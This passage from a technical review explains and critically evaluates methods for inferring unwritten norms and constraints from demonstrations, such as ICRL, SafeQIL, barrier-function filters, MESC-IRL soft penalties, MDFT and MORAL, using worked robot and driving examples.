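Constrained reinforcement learning needs a cost function, but an unwritten norm doesn't have one. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) alternates between inferring the cost function and training the policy.

Suppose there are two forbidden short cuts to the house, one through the garden and a slightly slower one across a neighbour's drive. In the first round the robot trains without any constraint and cuts through the garden. None of the demonstrators did this, so the algorithm changes the constraint to forbid the garden. In the second round the robot crosses the drive, and the algorithm forbids that too. In the third round the robot takes the pavement, as the demonstrators did, and the algorithm stops.

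The algorithm never forbids the long detour, because a robot that always takes the best permitted route never tries it. Many ICRL methods instead train a maximum entropy policy, which sometimes takes the detour, so they can forbid it by mistake.

According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ICRL algorithms generally treat the task reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations.

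When a neural network estimates the probability that each step is allowed, one common method multiplies these probabilities to judge a whole trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that this is too strict. If a trajectory has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being allowed, the product is about 0.37, so the method rates a harmless trajectory as more likely forbidden than allowed.

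Zhang and colleagues point out that ICRL can also be unsafe to run, because the agent usually has to explore and may break the constraint while exploring. In the example, the robot actually drives through the garden in the first round, so these rounds should take place in a simulator.

### Replacing ICRL with ordinary IRL

ICRL has three nested loops. The innermost trains the policy, the next adjusts the multiplier, and the outermost refits the constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this structure as inherently complex, and *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* suggests the resulting problem may be harder to solve than the original IRL problem.

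Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the middle loop. This can work because the policy in the Lagrangian maximises $r-\nu c$, so only the product $\nu c$ affects it. A multiplier of 2 with a cost of 0.5 gives the same policy as a multiplier of 1 with a cost of 1. Ordinary IRL can therefore keep the known task reward and learn the product as a correction to it. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, which describes the same work, says that constraint inference and ordinary IRL are equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions.

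Hugessen and colleagues report that their version matches or outperforms earlier methods on a set of simulated control tasks and is easier to implement and tune. The comparison is their own, but the result is plausible given the equivalence, and a later test by Papadopoulos and Vouros gives it some indirect support.

The simplification makes the learned correction a fixed penalty. A penalty of 0.4 per person, for example, would fail on the street with roadworks just as the hand-written one did. An inferred cost function with a budget would still work there, after more training to find the new multiplier.

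### A test with human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared several of these approaches using human demonstrations, which are rare in this field's experiments. For each of four simulated tasks, they recorded 40 trajectories of a person steering a robot with a keyboard. The agents could observe the task reward but not the cost of breaking a constraint.

Their own method, SafeQIL, infers no explicit constraint. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, then gives the agent a mixture of task reward and a penalty:

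$$R=p\,r+(1-p)\ln p$$

With a task reward of 1, a state with $p$ = 0.9 is worth 0.89 and a state with $p$ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the Q-value of an unfamiliar state from rising above that of a similar state in the demonstrations, so that a large reward does not make the unfamiliar state too attractive.

The table gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost per episode. The unconstrained agent learned from the task reward alone. VICRL is a version of ICRL that infers a probability distribution over constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran standard ICRL with two groups of settings, and the table shows the results from the group with the lower safety cost. The imitation agent's only reward came from a classifier that compared its behaviour with the demonstrations.

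| Task | Human | Unconstrained | ICRL | VICRL | Imitation | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 8.2 / 34.1 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Drive a car to buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −15.8 / 145.9 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
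| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 1.2 / 178.8 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

The people completed every task without a violation, and no agent matched them. On the first task, VICRL had a higher cost than the agent with no constraint, as did ICRL with its other settings (62.6).

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than ICRL on every task, but VICRL had the lowest cost on three of the four. Papadopoulos and Vouros prefer SafeQIL for its balance of reward and cost. That is reasonable for the circling task, where VICRL is also good, but on the two car tasks SafeQIL's reward was negative, so it mostly avoided violations without completing the tasks. Each figure averages only three training runs, which can differ widely. On the button task, SafeQIL's average cost was 70.1 with a standard deviation of 73.0.

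The imitation results are relevant to Hugessen and colleagues' claim. Imitation resembles IRL and has no separate constraint, yet its cost was lower than ICRL's on three of the four tasks, though only barely on one. Unlike imitation, their method also uses the task reward, but the comparison gives little reason to think that ICRL's extra loop is worthwhile.

### Filtering a controller's actions

The methods above all train the norm into the policy. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) instead leaves the task controller unchanged and places a filter after it. If the controller proposes an unsafe action, the filter replaces it with the closest safe action.

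The filter uses a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is zero or more when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is unsafe. An action $u$ is acceptable if

$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha B(x)\ge 0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is, in the simplest case, a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach it.

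Suppose the robot must stay at least one metre from a bus queue and can change speed instantly. Let $B$ be its distance from the queue minus one metre, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5 per second. At three metres, $B$ is 2 metres, so the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 1.5 metres the limit is 0.25 m/s, and at one metre it is zero. If the task controller outputs an approach speed of 0.8 m/s at 1.5 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.25 m/s.

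Here the designer knows the one-metre rule. Yang and Sibai want to cover norms that are harder to state, such as not tailgating, so they infer the constraint from demonstrations with a version of ICRL. They use it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe and train a neural network on these labels to serve as $B$. The designer has to supply the robot's equations of motion and a task controller.

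They tested the filter on four simulated systems, using demonstrations from programs that already had a barrier function. The last two columns show results for the same kind of filter with correct labels.

| System | Collisions | Successes | Collisions, correct labels | Successes, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a round obstacle | 0.0% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
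| Car with a limited turning rate | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai describe the performance as comparable to that with correct labels. This is fair for the pendulum and the car, but the quadrotor crashed about eleven times as often as with correct labels, partly because they took a shortcut to speed up training. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%, and training took about 25% longer. Even with the shortcut, the quadrotor crashed much less often than with two earlier methods of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, which had crash rates of 65.7% and 75%.

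### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Better labels require better demonstrations, which a designer may be able to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes an algorithm that selects the start and goal of the next demonstration. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the forbidden area and the uncertainty at every point. It then samples a plausible boundary from the model and finds the most uncertain point on it. It places the start and goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should run along the boundary at that point.

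For example, if the designer isn't sure how far a private lawn extends behind a house, the algorithm would request a walk between two places on either side of the corner in question. A walker in a hurry would cut the corner as closely as the norm allows, so the path would show where the lawn ends.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, against 94.2% with random choices. For three obstacles and a simpler vehicle, accuracy was 99.6% to 100%, against 94.9% to 99.1% with random choices. The demonstrations in these simulations came from a program that minimised a measure of path length. People take less direct routes and may not walk close enough to the boundary to reveal it.

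The algorithm is also difficult to use for norms in practice. It only required the model to give most starts and goals a 55% chance of being permitted, and some starts a 30% chance. A person asked for a demonstration would therefore sometimes have to answer that nobody should be standing at the start in the first place. The algorithm has no way to use that answer, although it would be informative.

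### When a norm changes

Norms change after a robot has learned them. Suppose the garden is closed to walkers. Parents now wait with prams on the pavement outside a new nursery, so people begin to avoid the pavement too, and everyone takes the detour.

Scobee and Sastry's method can detect the new prohibition because it compares recordings with a baseline model of how people would behave under the constraints found so far. The volunteers' walks through the empty room provided such a baseline. With only the garden forbidden, the detour has a probability of 0.119 under the model. One detour is weak evidence, but the chance of three in a row is about 0.17%. Forbidding the pavement would reduce the divergence by 2.13, far above both thresholds considered earlier.

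The designer first has to discard the recordings from before the nursery opened, because they include trips along the pavement.

A norm that disappears is harder to detect. If the garden becomes a public park, the first person to cross it takes an action that has zero probability under the model. The method can't determine whether the norm has ended or someone has broken it. The robot can't learn of the change from its own experience, because it never enters the garden. The designer would have to notice the change some other way, or rerun the inference on recent recordings and accept that a single trespasser in them could remove the constraint.

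Once the designer knows about the change, the work depends on where the system stores the norm.

| Design | Where the norm is stored | If the norm itself changes | If only its strictness or priority changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | Counts of people's actions | Collect new counts, retrain the policy | Change the scale factors, retrain the policy |
| Policy orchestration | Inferred reward and constraint policy | Rerun IRL, retrain the constraint policy and the orchestrator | Change λ, retrain the orchestrator |
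| Constrained reinforcement learning | Cost function | Refit the cost function, retrain the multiplier and the policy | Change the budget, retrain the multiplier and the policy |
| SafeQIL | Classifier and Q-values | Record new demonstrations, retrain everything | No separate setting |
| Safety filter | Barrier function | Refit the constraint, retrain the barrier function | Change the threshold for labelling states unsafe, retrain the barrier function |

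Policy orchestration and safety filters leave the part of the system that does the task unchanged. This is an advantage if the task took a long time to learn, as long as the new norm doesn't require a new way of doing it. If the robot has only learned to reach the house through the garden, a filter can stop it at the gate, but the robot still won't know another route.

The same problem arises when a designer adds an entry to a list of forbidden actions without retraining the policy. The ban takes effect at once, but the robot's Q-values still include the benefit of the garden route. The robot heads for the gate, finds the next move forbidden and turns back. At the corner, the garden route still has the highest Q-value, so the robot heads for the gate again. It may never deliver the parcel, even though it obeys the new norm.

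Ethics shaping is slow to revise if the designer keeps all the old data. Suppose 100 recorded people went round the queue and none went through, and then the norm disappears and everyone goes through. Wu and Lin's formula depends on the difference between the counts, so it takes 100 new recordings before the two actions are equally likely. Keeping only recent counts, as they suggest, would shorten the delay, but the robot could then also lose a norm that applies to situations people seldom meet.

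Changing λ is quick by comparison, but it can't correct a mistaken norm. If Pac-Man may now eat the blue ghost but no others, a lower λ would make him more willing to eat every ghost. The designer needs a new feature for the blue ghost, new demonstrations and a new constraint policy.

### Using a learned norm somewhere else

A constraint learned for one robot or place may have to be relearned for another, depending on what the inference captured. Yang and Sibai cite a proof that an ideal version of their inference finds both the failures themselves and all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failing. For example, if a robot travelling at full speed half a metre from the queue can't stop in time, the ideal constraint forbids that state even though the robot hasn't hit anyone yet. The constraint therefore depends on the robot's brakes. If a heavier robot used the same constraint,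 it would be allowed to reach some speeds and distances from which it couldn't stop in time.

In *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Blandin and Kash (2024) tried to learn a norm in a form that would transfer. They studied programs that classify people, for example by predicting who has a high income, and that trade accuracy against fairness between groups. One measure of fairness is demographic parity, which is highest when a program makes positive predictions at the same rate for each group. If it predicts a high income for 40% of white people and 25% of others, the gap is 0.15 and the score is 0.85. Another measure, equal opportunity, is the same comparison restricted to people who actually have high incomes.

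The FairIRL algorithm uses measures of accuracy and various kinds of fairness as the features in linear IRL. It finds weights for these features that would explain an expert's past decisions, then uses the weights to train a new classifier on other data.

The experts didn't know the right answers when they made their decisions. If the algorithm had used those answers, it could have built a perfectly accurate classifier and inferred that the experts made their mistakes on purpose. Blandin and Kash therefore required the learned classifier to make the same decision about people who look alike in the data, even if the right answers for them differed.

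The experts were four existing fairness algorithms. In one test, FairIRL learned weights from their decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to train classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. Blandin and Kash compared these classifiers with experts trained directly on the Mississippi data and with clones trained to copy the Massachusetts decisions. FairIRL generally came closer to the experts than the clones did. The main exceptions were two fairness measures that its features could not represent directly. Wu and Lin acknowledged this ability to carry learned weights over to new situations as an advantage of IRL.

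In a harder test, FairIRL applied weights learned from predictions of personal income to house prices in Boston. The clones could not be used on the new data because its variables were different. The classifiers behaved very much like the two experts whose aims were among FairIRL's features, and reasonably like the other two. FairIRL needed data on the actual house prices in Boston, but no expert decisions about them.

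These results are encouraging evidence that a formula can be moved from one dataset to another, but weaker evidence that a norm can be. The experts were programs with stated aims, and two of those aims were already on FairIRL's list of features. Also, the cases in the Boston data are districts rather than people, grouped by whether their share of Black residents is above the median. Demographic parity there means predicting high house prices equally often for both groups of districts, which may not matter at all to someone who cares about equal treatment of individuals.

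## What if people break a norm when enough is at stake?

Suppose 100 recordings show drivers on a road with a solid line down the middle, which they are not allowed to cross. In 99 of them, the driver is stuck behind a slow tractor and stays there. In the other, a cyclist falls in front of the car and the driver swerves across the line. Most people would say that all 100 drove well.

Hard-constraint inference can't learn this norm if it represents crossing the line as a single feature. One recorded crossing rules out the prohibition, as one trespasser did for the garden, so a car trained on the result will cross the line to overtake every tractor. If the designer discards that recording as a violation, the algorithm forbids crossing altogether, and the car may hit a fallen cyclist instead of crossing the line. A narrower candidate constraint, such as "no crossing while nobody is in danger",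 would avoid both mistakes, but the designer would have to think of every exception in advance.

### A price for breaking the norm

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer a penalty for crossing instead of a ban. Their method, MESC-IRL, holds the known task reward fixed and subtracts a second function that it learns from the demonstrations:

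$$R^{C}(s,a,s')=R^{N}(s,a,s')-w\cdot\phi(s,a,s')$$

$R^N$ is the designer's task reward, $R^C$ is the reward that people seem to follow, and $w$ contains one penalty for each feature. MESC-IRL fits the penalties by maximum entropy, so a penalty rises when the model predicts more violations than people committed. The simplified form of ICRL described earlier learns the same kind of correction.

In the driving example, suppose overtaking the tractor earns a reward of 2 and avoiding the cyclist earns 20. With no penalty, the model predicts that about 88 of the 100 drivers will cross, but only one did. Learning raises the penalty until the predicted number is also one, which happens at a penalty of about 13.3. A car that maximises the combined reward stays behind the tractor but swerves to avoid the cyclist.

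This answer depends on the swerving driver, because without that driver the penalty would rise without end. It also depends on the task reward counting harm to the cyclist. If the reward covered only speed, the penalty would settle at about 6.6, swerving would gain nothing, and the car would drive straight on. The designer could prevent this by adding a feature for hitting people, so that the method fits a penalty for that too.

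In Glazier and colleagues' experiments, the feature list has 92 entries: 81 grid squares, eight directions of movement and three colour labels (blue, green and none). A penalty can therefore apply to a particular place, an action or a kind of place. In driving, for example, these might be a particular bend, steering left, and solid lines in general.

The method also works when actions have random outcomes. The penalty depends on the state the agent ends up in, and the model includes the probability of each outcome. If cars sometimes skid over the line on ice, the model gives accidental crossings some probability. Under Scobee and Sastry's original method, a single skid would count as proof that crossing is allowed.

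### Reading a penalty as a degree

A penalty of 13.3 means little without knowing the scale of the other rewards. Glazier and colleagues convert it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p-\sigma)/\sigma}}$$

Here $p$ is the penalty and $\sigma$ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without the penalties. If $\sigma$ is 5, a penalty of 13.3 gives 0.84 and a penalty of 5 gives 0.5.

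They call $\zeta$ the probability that something is forbidden, but it is better read as the degree to which that thing is forbidden. It measures the size of a penalty relative to the spread of rewards, and does not directly depend on how many recordings support the penalty. Ten drivers and ten thousand would give the same $\zeta$ if they led to the same penalty and spread. A penalty of zero gives 0.27, which is high for the probability that a harmless act is forbidden. The Bayesian methods described earlier are a better guide to how strong the evidence is.

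### Results on grids

The tests used 9 by 9 grids. A straight move subtracts 4 from the total reward, a diagonal move subtracts about 5.7, and each broken constraint subtracts 50. Reaching the goal adds 10. A program with access to the constraints generated the demonstrations.

Glazier and colleagues first compared MESC-IRL with Scobee and Sastry's method on a single grid with hard constraints and no randomness. They drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations and counted anything with a $\zeta$ of at least 0.6 as forbidden. MESC-IRL did as well or better at avoiding false constraints and reproduced the demonstrated behaviour about equally well. A threshold above 0.7 gave fewer false constraints but a worse match to the behaviour.

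They then tried random grids with soft constraints, where each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. Each grid had six blue squares, six green squares and six individually penalised squares. They report that the method "almost never adds constraints that are not present", even with few demonstrations.

That claim depends on a lenient way of counting errors. A harmless feature counted as an error only if its learned $\zeta$ exceeded its true $\zeta$ by more than a set margin, and the claim is strongest for a margin of 0.2. If the true $\zeta$ came from the same formula as the learned one, it was 0.27 for a harmless feature, so a false penalty counted as an error only if the learned $\zeta$ was above 0.47.

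The third test was whether penalties carry over to a new place. The method learned from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then received 50 more on a grid with a different start, goal and layout. Over 50 repetitions, it learned faster and earned a higher average reward when it started from the old penalties than when it started from scratch. This is plausible because a penalty on blue squares still applies after the squares move, unlike a penalty on a specific location, such as one bend in a road.

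### A model of deliberation

An agent that maximises a reward with fixed penalties makes the same choice every time it faces the same options, but people often don't. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) want agents to make trade-offs as people do, including irrational ones. They learn the penalties with MESC-IRL, then compute a task policy without the penalties and a constraint policy with them. They combine the two policies using multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT) instead of the bandit orchestrator. MDFT is a psychological model in which a person's attention moves between the attributes of the options while a preference for each option builds up.

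The two policies serve as the attributes, and the probability that a policy gives an action is the action's score. The driver behind the tractor might face these options:

| Action | Score under the task policy | Score under the constraint policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Straddle the line | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Stay behind | 1/6 | 1/2 |

All preferences start at zero. At each step, the model picks one policy at random, for example the task policy with probability 0.55 and the constraint policy with probability 0.45. It compares each action's score under that policy with the average score of the other actions. The preferences then change according to

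$$P(t+1)=S\,P(t)+V(t+1)$$

where $V$ contains the comparisons. The matrix $S$ keeps 90% of each earlier preference and makes similar options inhibit each other.

Suppose the driver attends first to the task policy. Overtaking scores 1/2 and the other options average 1/4, so the preference for overtaking becomes 0.25. The preference for straddling stays at 0, and the preference for staying behind drops to −0.25. At the second step, the driver attends to the constraint policy, which reverses the comparisons. If we ignore the slight inhibition between the two extremes, the preference for overtaking is now 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.025, and the preference for staying behind is 0.025. If attention stays on the constraint policy for a third step, these values become −0.2725 and 0.2725. If deliberation ends there, the driver stays behind the tractor. On another run, attention might shift differently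 and the driver might overtake.

The preference for straddling stays at zero because its comparison is zero under both policies and the inhibition from the other two options cancels out. This conflicts with a claim by Glazier and colleagues, who use the same scores and weights to illustrate the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option over two extremes. They say that MDFT can produce this effect and a weighted average of the policies can't. They are right about the average, which always gives the middle option 1/3 and one of the others at least as much. But under their printed equations, MDFT never chooses the middle option. Versions of the theory that add random noise to the comparisons can produce the effect, so the problem may be a simplified description.

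They also fitted MDFT to 100 randomly generated weighted averages to test whether it could imitate them. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical, was 0.024. This suggests that MDFT can usually imitate averaging, but it isn't evidence about how people decide.

Next, the researchers compared the ways of combining policies on 100 random grids, with 200 simulated trajectories for each setting. At every weighting, the MDFT agent took shorter routes and broke fewer constraints than the weighted-average agent. It also stayed closer to the demonstrations, especially when the constraint policy had a large weight.

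Part of this advantage probably has nothing to do with human deliberation. When one policy has all the weight, the MDFT agent always takes that policy's best action, while the averaging agent picks at random according to the policy's probabilities and so sometimes takes a poor one. An averaging agent that always took its most probable action would have been a fairer comparison. The demonstrations also came from an optimal program, so matching them closely isn't evidence of human-like choices. The experiments did not include the bandit orchestrator.

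### A comparison with people

In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2022) collected the missing human data. They wrote a question for each of the 81 squares of a grid, presenting the available moves as roads at a junction. Each road had a speed score and a safety score. They recruited 185 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and received about 21 answers per square. They calculated how often people chose each move, then generated 200 "human" routes by drawing each move according to those frequencies.

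At every setting, MDFT matched these routes better than the weighted average did. The closest match, with a divergence of 0.262, used weights of 0.2 on the task policy and 0.8 on the constraint policy. Loreggia and colleagues conclude that the participants cared much more about safety than speed.

This is better evidence than the simulations, but the test favoured the model. Participants saw scores that were the two policies' probabilities multiplied by 100, so they were weighing the same numbers that MDFT uses. None of them planned a whole route, and no question involved an emergency that might justify breaking a rule. The match is also only moderate, given that the greatest possible divergence is 1 or about 0.69, depending on the base of the logarithm.

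Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, also used MDFT, as the slow part of a system whose fast part relies on past experience. They call the system's routes human-like because the routes resemble those MDFT generates, so the result does not add evidence about people.

### Limits on expected violations

A soft constraint can also be a limit on average violations, like the budgets described earlier. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, by Gaurav and colleagues, fixes such a limit and learns the costs that count towards it. Like ICRL, the method alternates between training a policy and adjusting the costs, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the limit.

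On six simulated tasks, the mean squared error of the learned costs was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.41 for an earlier version of ICRL. But a more accurate constraint did not always lead to better imitation. On the half-cheetah, a running robot, the earlier version's behaviour was closer to the demonstrators' even though its constraint was less accurate. In one grid world, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped at random, because the agent explored more states. The error was back at 0.08 when half of the moves slipped.

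Gaurav and colleagues also used about 100 recordings of real drivers on German motorways. The learned constraint required a larger gap to the car in front at higher speeds, about 60 to 80 metres at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 metres at 144 km/h, measured between the cars' centres. The pattern is sensible, but nobody knows the true constraint, so we can't measure how accurate the learned one is.

In the example of the driver and the cyclist, a limit on the average number of crossings can work worse than a penalty. Suppose the limit is one crossing per 100 trips and all crossings cost the same. On a road where a cyclist falls once in 100 trips, the best policy uses the whole allowance to avoid cyclists. On a safer road, where a cyclist falls once in 1,000 trips, the car has nine crossings left over per 1,000 trips and uses them to overtake tractors. On a road with two falls per 100 trips, the car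 can swerve for only one of them. A penalty of 13.3 gives the right choice on all three roads.

A more detailed cost function could lower the penalty for crossing when someone is in danger, but learning it would require enough recorded emergencies. Limits on averages work better for norms about totals, such as how much noise a delivery robot may make in a street.

Some newer methods don't learn an explicit penalty for breaking a norm. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy to visit states and take actions about as often as the demonstrators did. The policy can copy a recorded swerve, but it gives a designer no penalty to weigh against the stakes of a different emergency. The method of Papadopoulos and Vouros aims to find actions that are likely to lead from a possibly unsafe state back to safety. This could help a car return to its lane after crossing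 the line, but it doesn't determine whether the car should have crossed.

### Exceptions and lapses

The driver who swerves for a cyclist makes a justified exception, a violation that people would accept if they knew the reason. A driver who overtakes the tractor because he is late commits a lapse, which he might admit was wrong. The penalty methods treat both as evidence of how much the norm matters.

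If ten of the 99 drivers behind the tractor had overtaken it, the fitted penalty for crossing would be about 4.2 instead of 13.3 on every future trip. The car would still stay behind one tractor, but it would overtake a convoy if doing so were worth 6. Gaurav and colleagues expect a related problem with their own method. If the demonstrators performed poorly, the method would probably infer constraints that made their performance look optimal.

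Asking people what they consider acceptable can help separate the two. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people about cutting in line at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. The survey covered 25 scenarios, and the analysis kept the answers of 301 participants. The share who approved varied gradually between scenarios, and no simple rule, such as allowing people to cut in unless they want the service the line is for, explained the pattern. Approval was most closely related to what people thought would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in.

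Awad and colleagues also suggest that a customer may usually skip the line for a glass of tap water but not for a soda, even if both cause the same delay. A robot that has learned only a penalty per person delayed can't make this distinction. It also needs a feature for why someone is skipping the line, which recordings of people's movements may not show. Awad and colleagues warn that learning from examples will fail when an exception is very different from anything in the training data.

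People's stated judgements aren't a perfect standard either. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that, in a study of who should receive a donated kidney, some participants changed opinions they had expressed earlier. Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, which may differ from what is right.

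The MDFT architecture models lapses anyway, for a good reason. It is meant for machines that work with people and warn them when they are about to act badly. A car designed on the assumption that every driver behaves perfectly would never warn an impatient one.

This justifies using the model to predict a driver, but not to control a car. Even a warning system needs a separate standard to decide which predicted actions are wrong. In the Mechanical Turk study, the researchers supplied that standard by placing the constraints on the grid. If a designer instead learned the constraints from drivers who routinely overtake tractors, the system might predict the next overtaking correctly and give no warning.

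## What if the demonstrators hold different values?

The drivers who overtook the tractor may well have accepted the rule they broke. But people also disagree about the rules themselves, and an algorithm that infers a single reward from everyone's demonstrations can produce one that matches nobody's values.

Suppose a town common has two shortcuts, one over the graves in an old churchyard and the other through a field where families picnic. Each saves three minutes over the path around the edge. Group A thinks it is wrong to walk on graves, and group B thinks it is wrong to walk through someone's picnic. Each group only mildly dislikes what the other condemns. We record 100 people from each group, give the model a task reward of 1 per minute saved, and use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a penalty for each shortcut.

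| | Group A | Group B | Both groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who cross the churchyard | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| People who cross the picnic field | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| People who take the long way | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Fitted penalty for walking on graves | 5.94 | 1.56 | 2.24 |
| Fitted penalty for disturbing a picnic | 1.56 | 5.94 | 2.24 |

For group A, crossing the picnic field is worth 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, taking the long way is worth 0, and crossing the churchyard is worth −2.94. For group B, the values for the field and the churchyard are swapped. Under the pooled reward, both short cuts are worth the same, 0.76. A robot that maximises the pooled reward always takes one of them, so on every trip it does something that 99 of the 100 people in one group avoided.

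Averaging the two groups' rewards gives the opposite result. Each short cut is then worth (1.44 − 2.94)/2 = −0.75, so the robot takes the long way. The results differ because pooling averages how often people cross, and the strength of a group's objection has little effect on that average. If ten people from group A had crossed the churchyard and ten had taken the long way, group A's penalty for graves would drop from 5.94 to 3, but the pooled penalty would drop only from 2.24 to 1.87.

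### When pooling is sound

Pooling works better if people share the same values and differ only by chance. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each demonstrator's weights are a common set of weights plus random noise:

$$w_i=w^{*}+\eta_i$$

The goal is a policy that performs well under the common weights $w^*$, even though no demonstrator acts on exactly those weights. The benchmark is a "uniform mixture", which picks one demonstrator at random and follows that person's policy for a whole trajectory.

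A learner that matches the pooled feature expectations does about as well as this mixture, because reward is a weighted sum of features. For $d$ features, the return is within $\varepsilon$ of the mixture's with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the recordings are long enough and the number of demonstrators satisfies

$$n\ge\frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

With four features and a discount factor of 0.9, returns can range from −20 to 20. For an error of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 106,000 people. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

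This part of the argument doesn't require people to agree. In the town, it guarantees only that the robot does about as well as a randomly chosen walker, and by group A's standards about 40% of walkers behave badly. The next step, which shows that the mixture itself is close to the best policy, relies on the assumption of common values. The gap between the mixture and the best policy grows with the noise and the number of features, and recording more people doesn't eliminate it.

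Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the mixture in the worst case. In an example from their experiments, three options have features (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the common weights are (1, 1), so the options are worth 2, 1 and 1. If the noise in each weight is normal with a standard deviation of 1, only about 36% of people choose the best option, and each of the other two is almost as popular. With additional features, two sets of common weights can have different best options and still produce exactly the same choices, so no amount of data is enough to identify the best option.

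For problems with a single decision, there is an algorithm that finds the best option whenever people's choices determine it. In simulations with 500 people, the algorithm could succeed every time, even when the best option was not the most popular.

To justify assuming common values, they cite John Rawls's comparison of morality with grammar. Speakers of a language share its rules but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and people may apply shared moral rules just as imperfectly. This could describe walkers who all dislike stepping on graves but sometimes forget to look down, but not groups A and B, whose differences are large. The proof also requires the noise in different weights to be independent, and in these groups anyone who minds graves more also minds picnics less.

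### A separate reward for each expert

A designer who knows which group each person belongs to can learn one reward per group and decide afterwards how to combine them. MORAL, short for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, does this with adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to produce behaviour like the demonstrators'. The other learns a score $f(s,a)$ and uses it to estimate the probability that an action came from the demonstrations:

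$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

If $e^{f}$ is 0.8 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, $D$ is 0.8. The policy earns more reward for actions with a high $D$, so it takes this one more often. When its probability reaches 0.8, $D$ is 0.5 and the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's choice of this action from the demonstrators'. The score $f$ then serves as the inferred reward. Unlike in linear IRL, the designer doesn't have to choose features.

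Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this method with a single norm. The agent earned its task reward by standing on one tile of a burning warehouse where lost workers wandered. In ten human demonstrations, people headed for the workers and ignored the tile. With a trade-off weight λ of 0.1 on the inferred reward, the agent picked up workers and still spent time on the tile. Peschl assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with each other and named conflicting norms as the next problem.

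*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) addresses that problem and also replaces the hand-set weight. It learns a reward for each expert, and may add the task reward as another component. It divides each learned reward by the return of a policy trained to imitate that expert, so that no expert dominates merely because their reward has a larger scale. The agent then maximises a weighted sum $w\cdot r$, whose weights are initially uncertain.

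At intervals during training, a person compares two of the agent's trajectories. The algorithm assumes that the person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid w)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot r(\tau_1)}}{e^{\,w\cdot r(\tau_1)}+e^{\,w\cdot r(\tau_2)}}$$

and updates its distribution over the weights by Bayes' rule. The agent then trains on the average weights until the next question.

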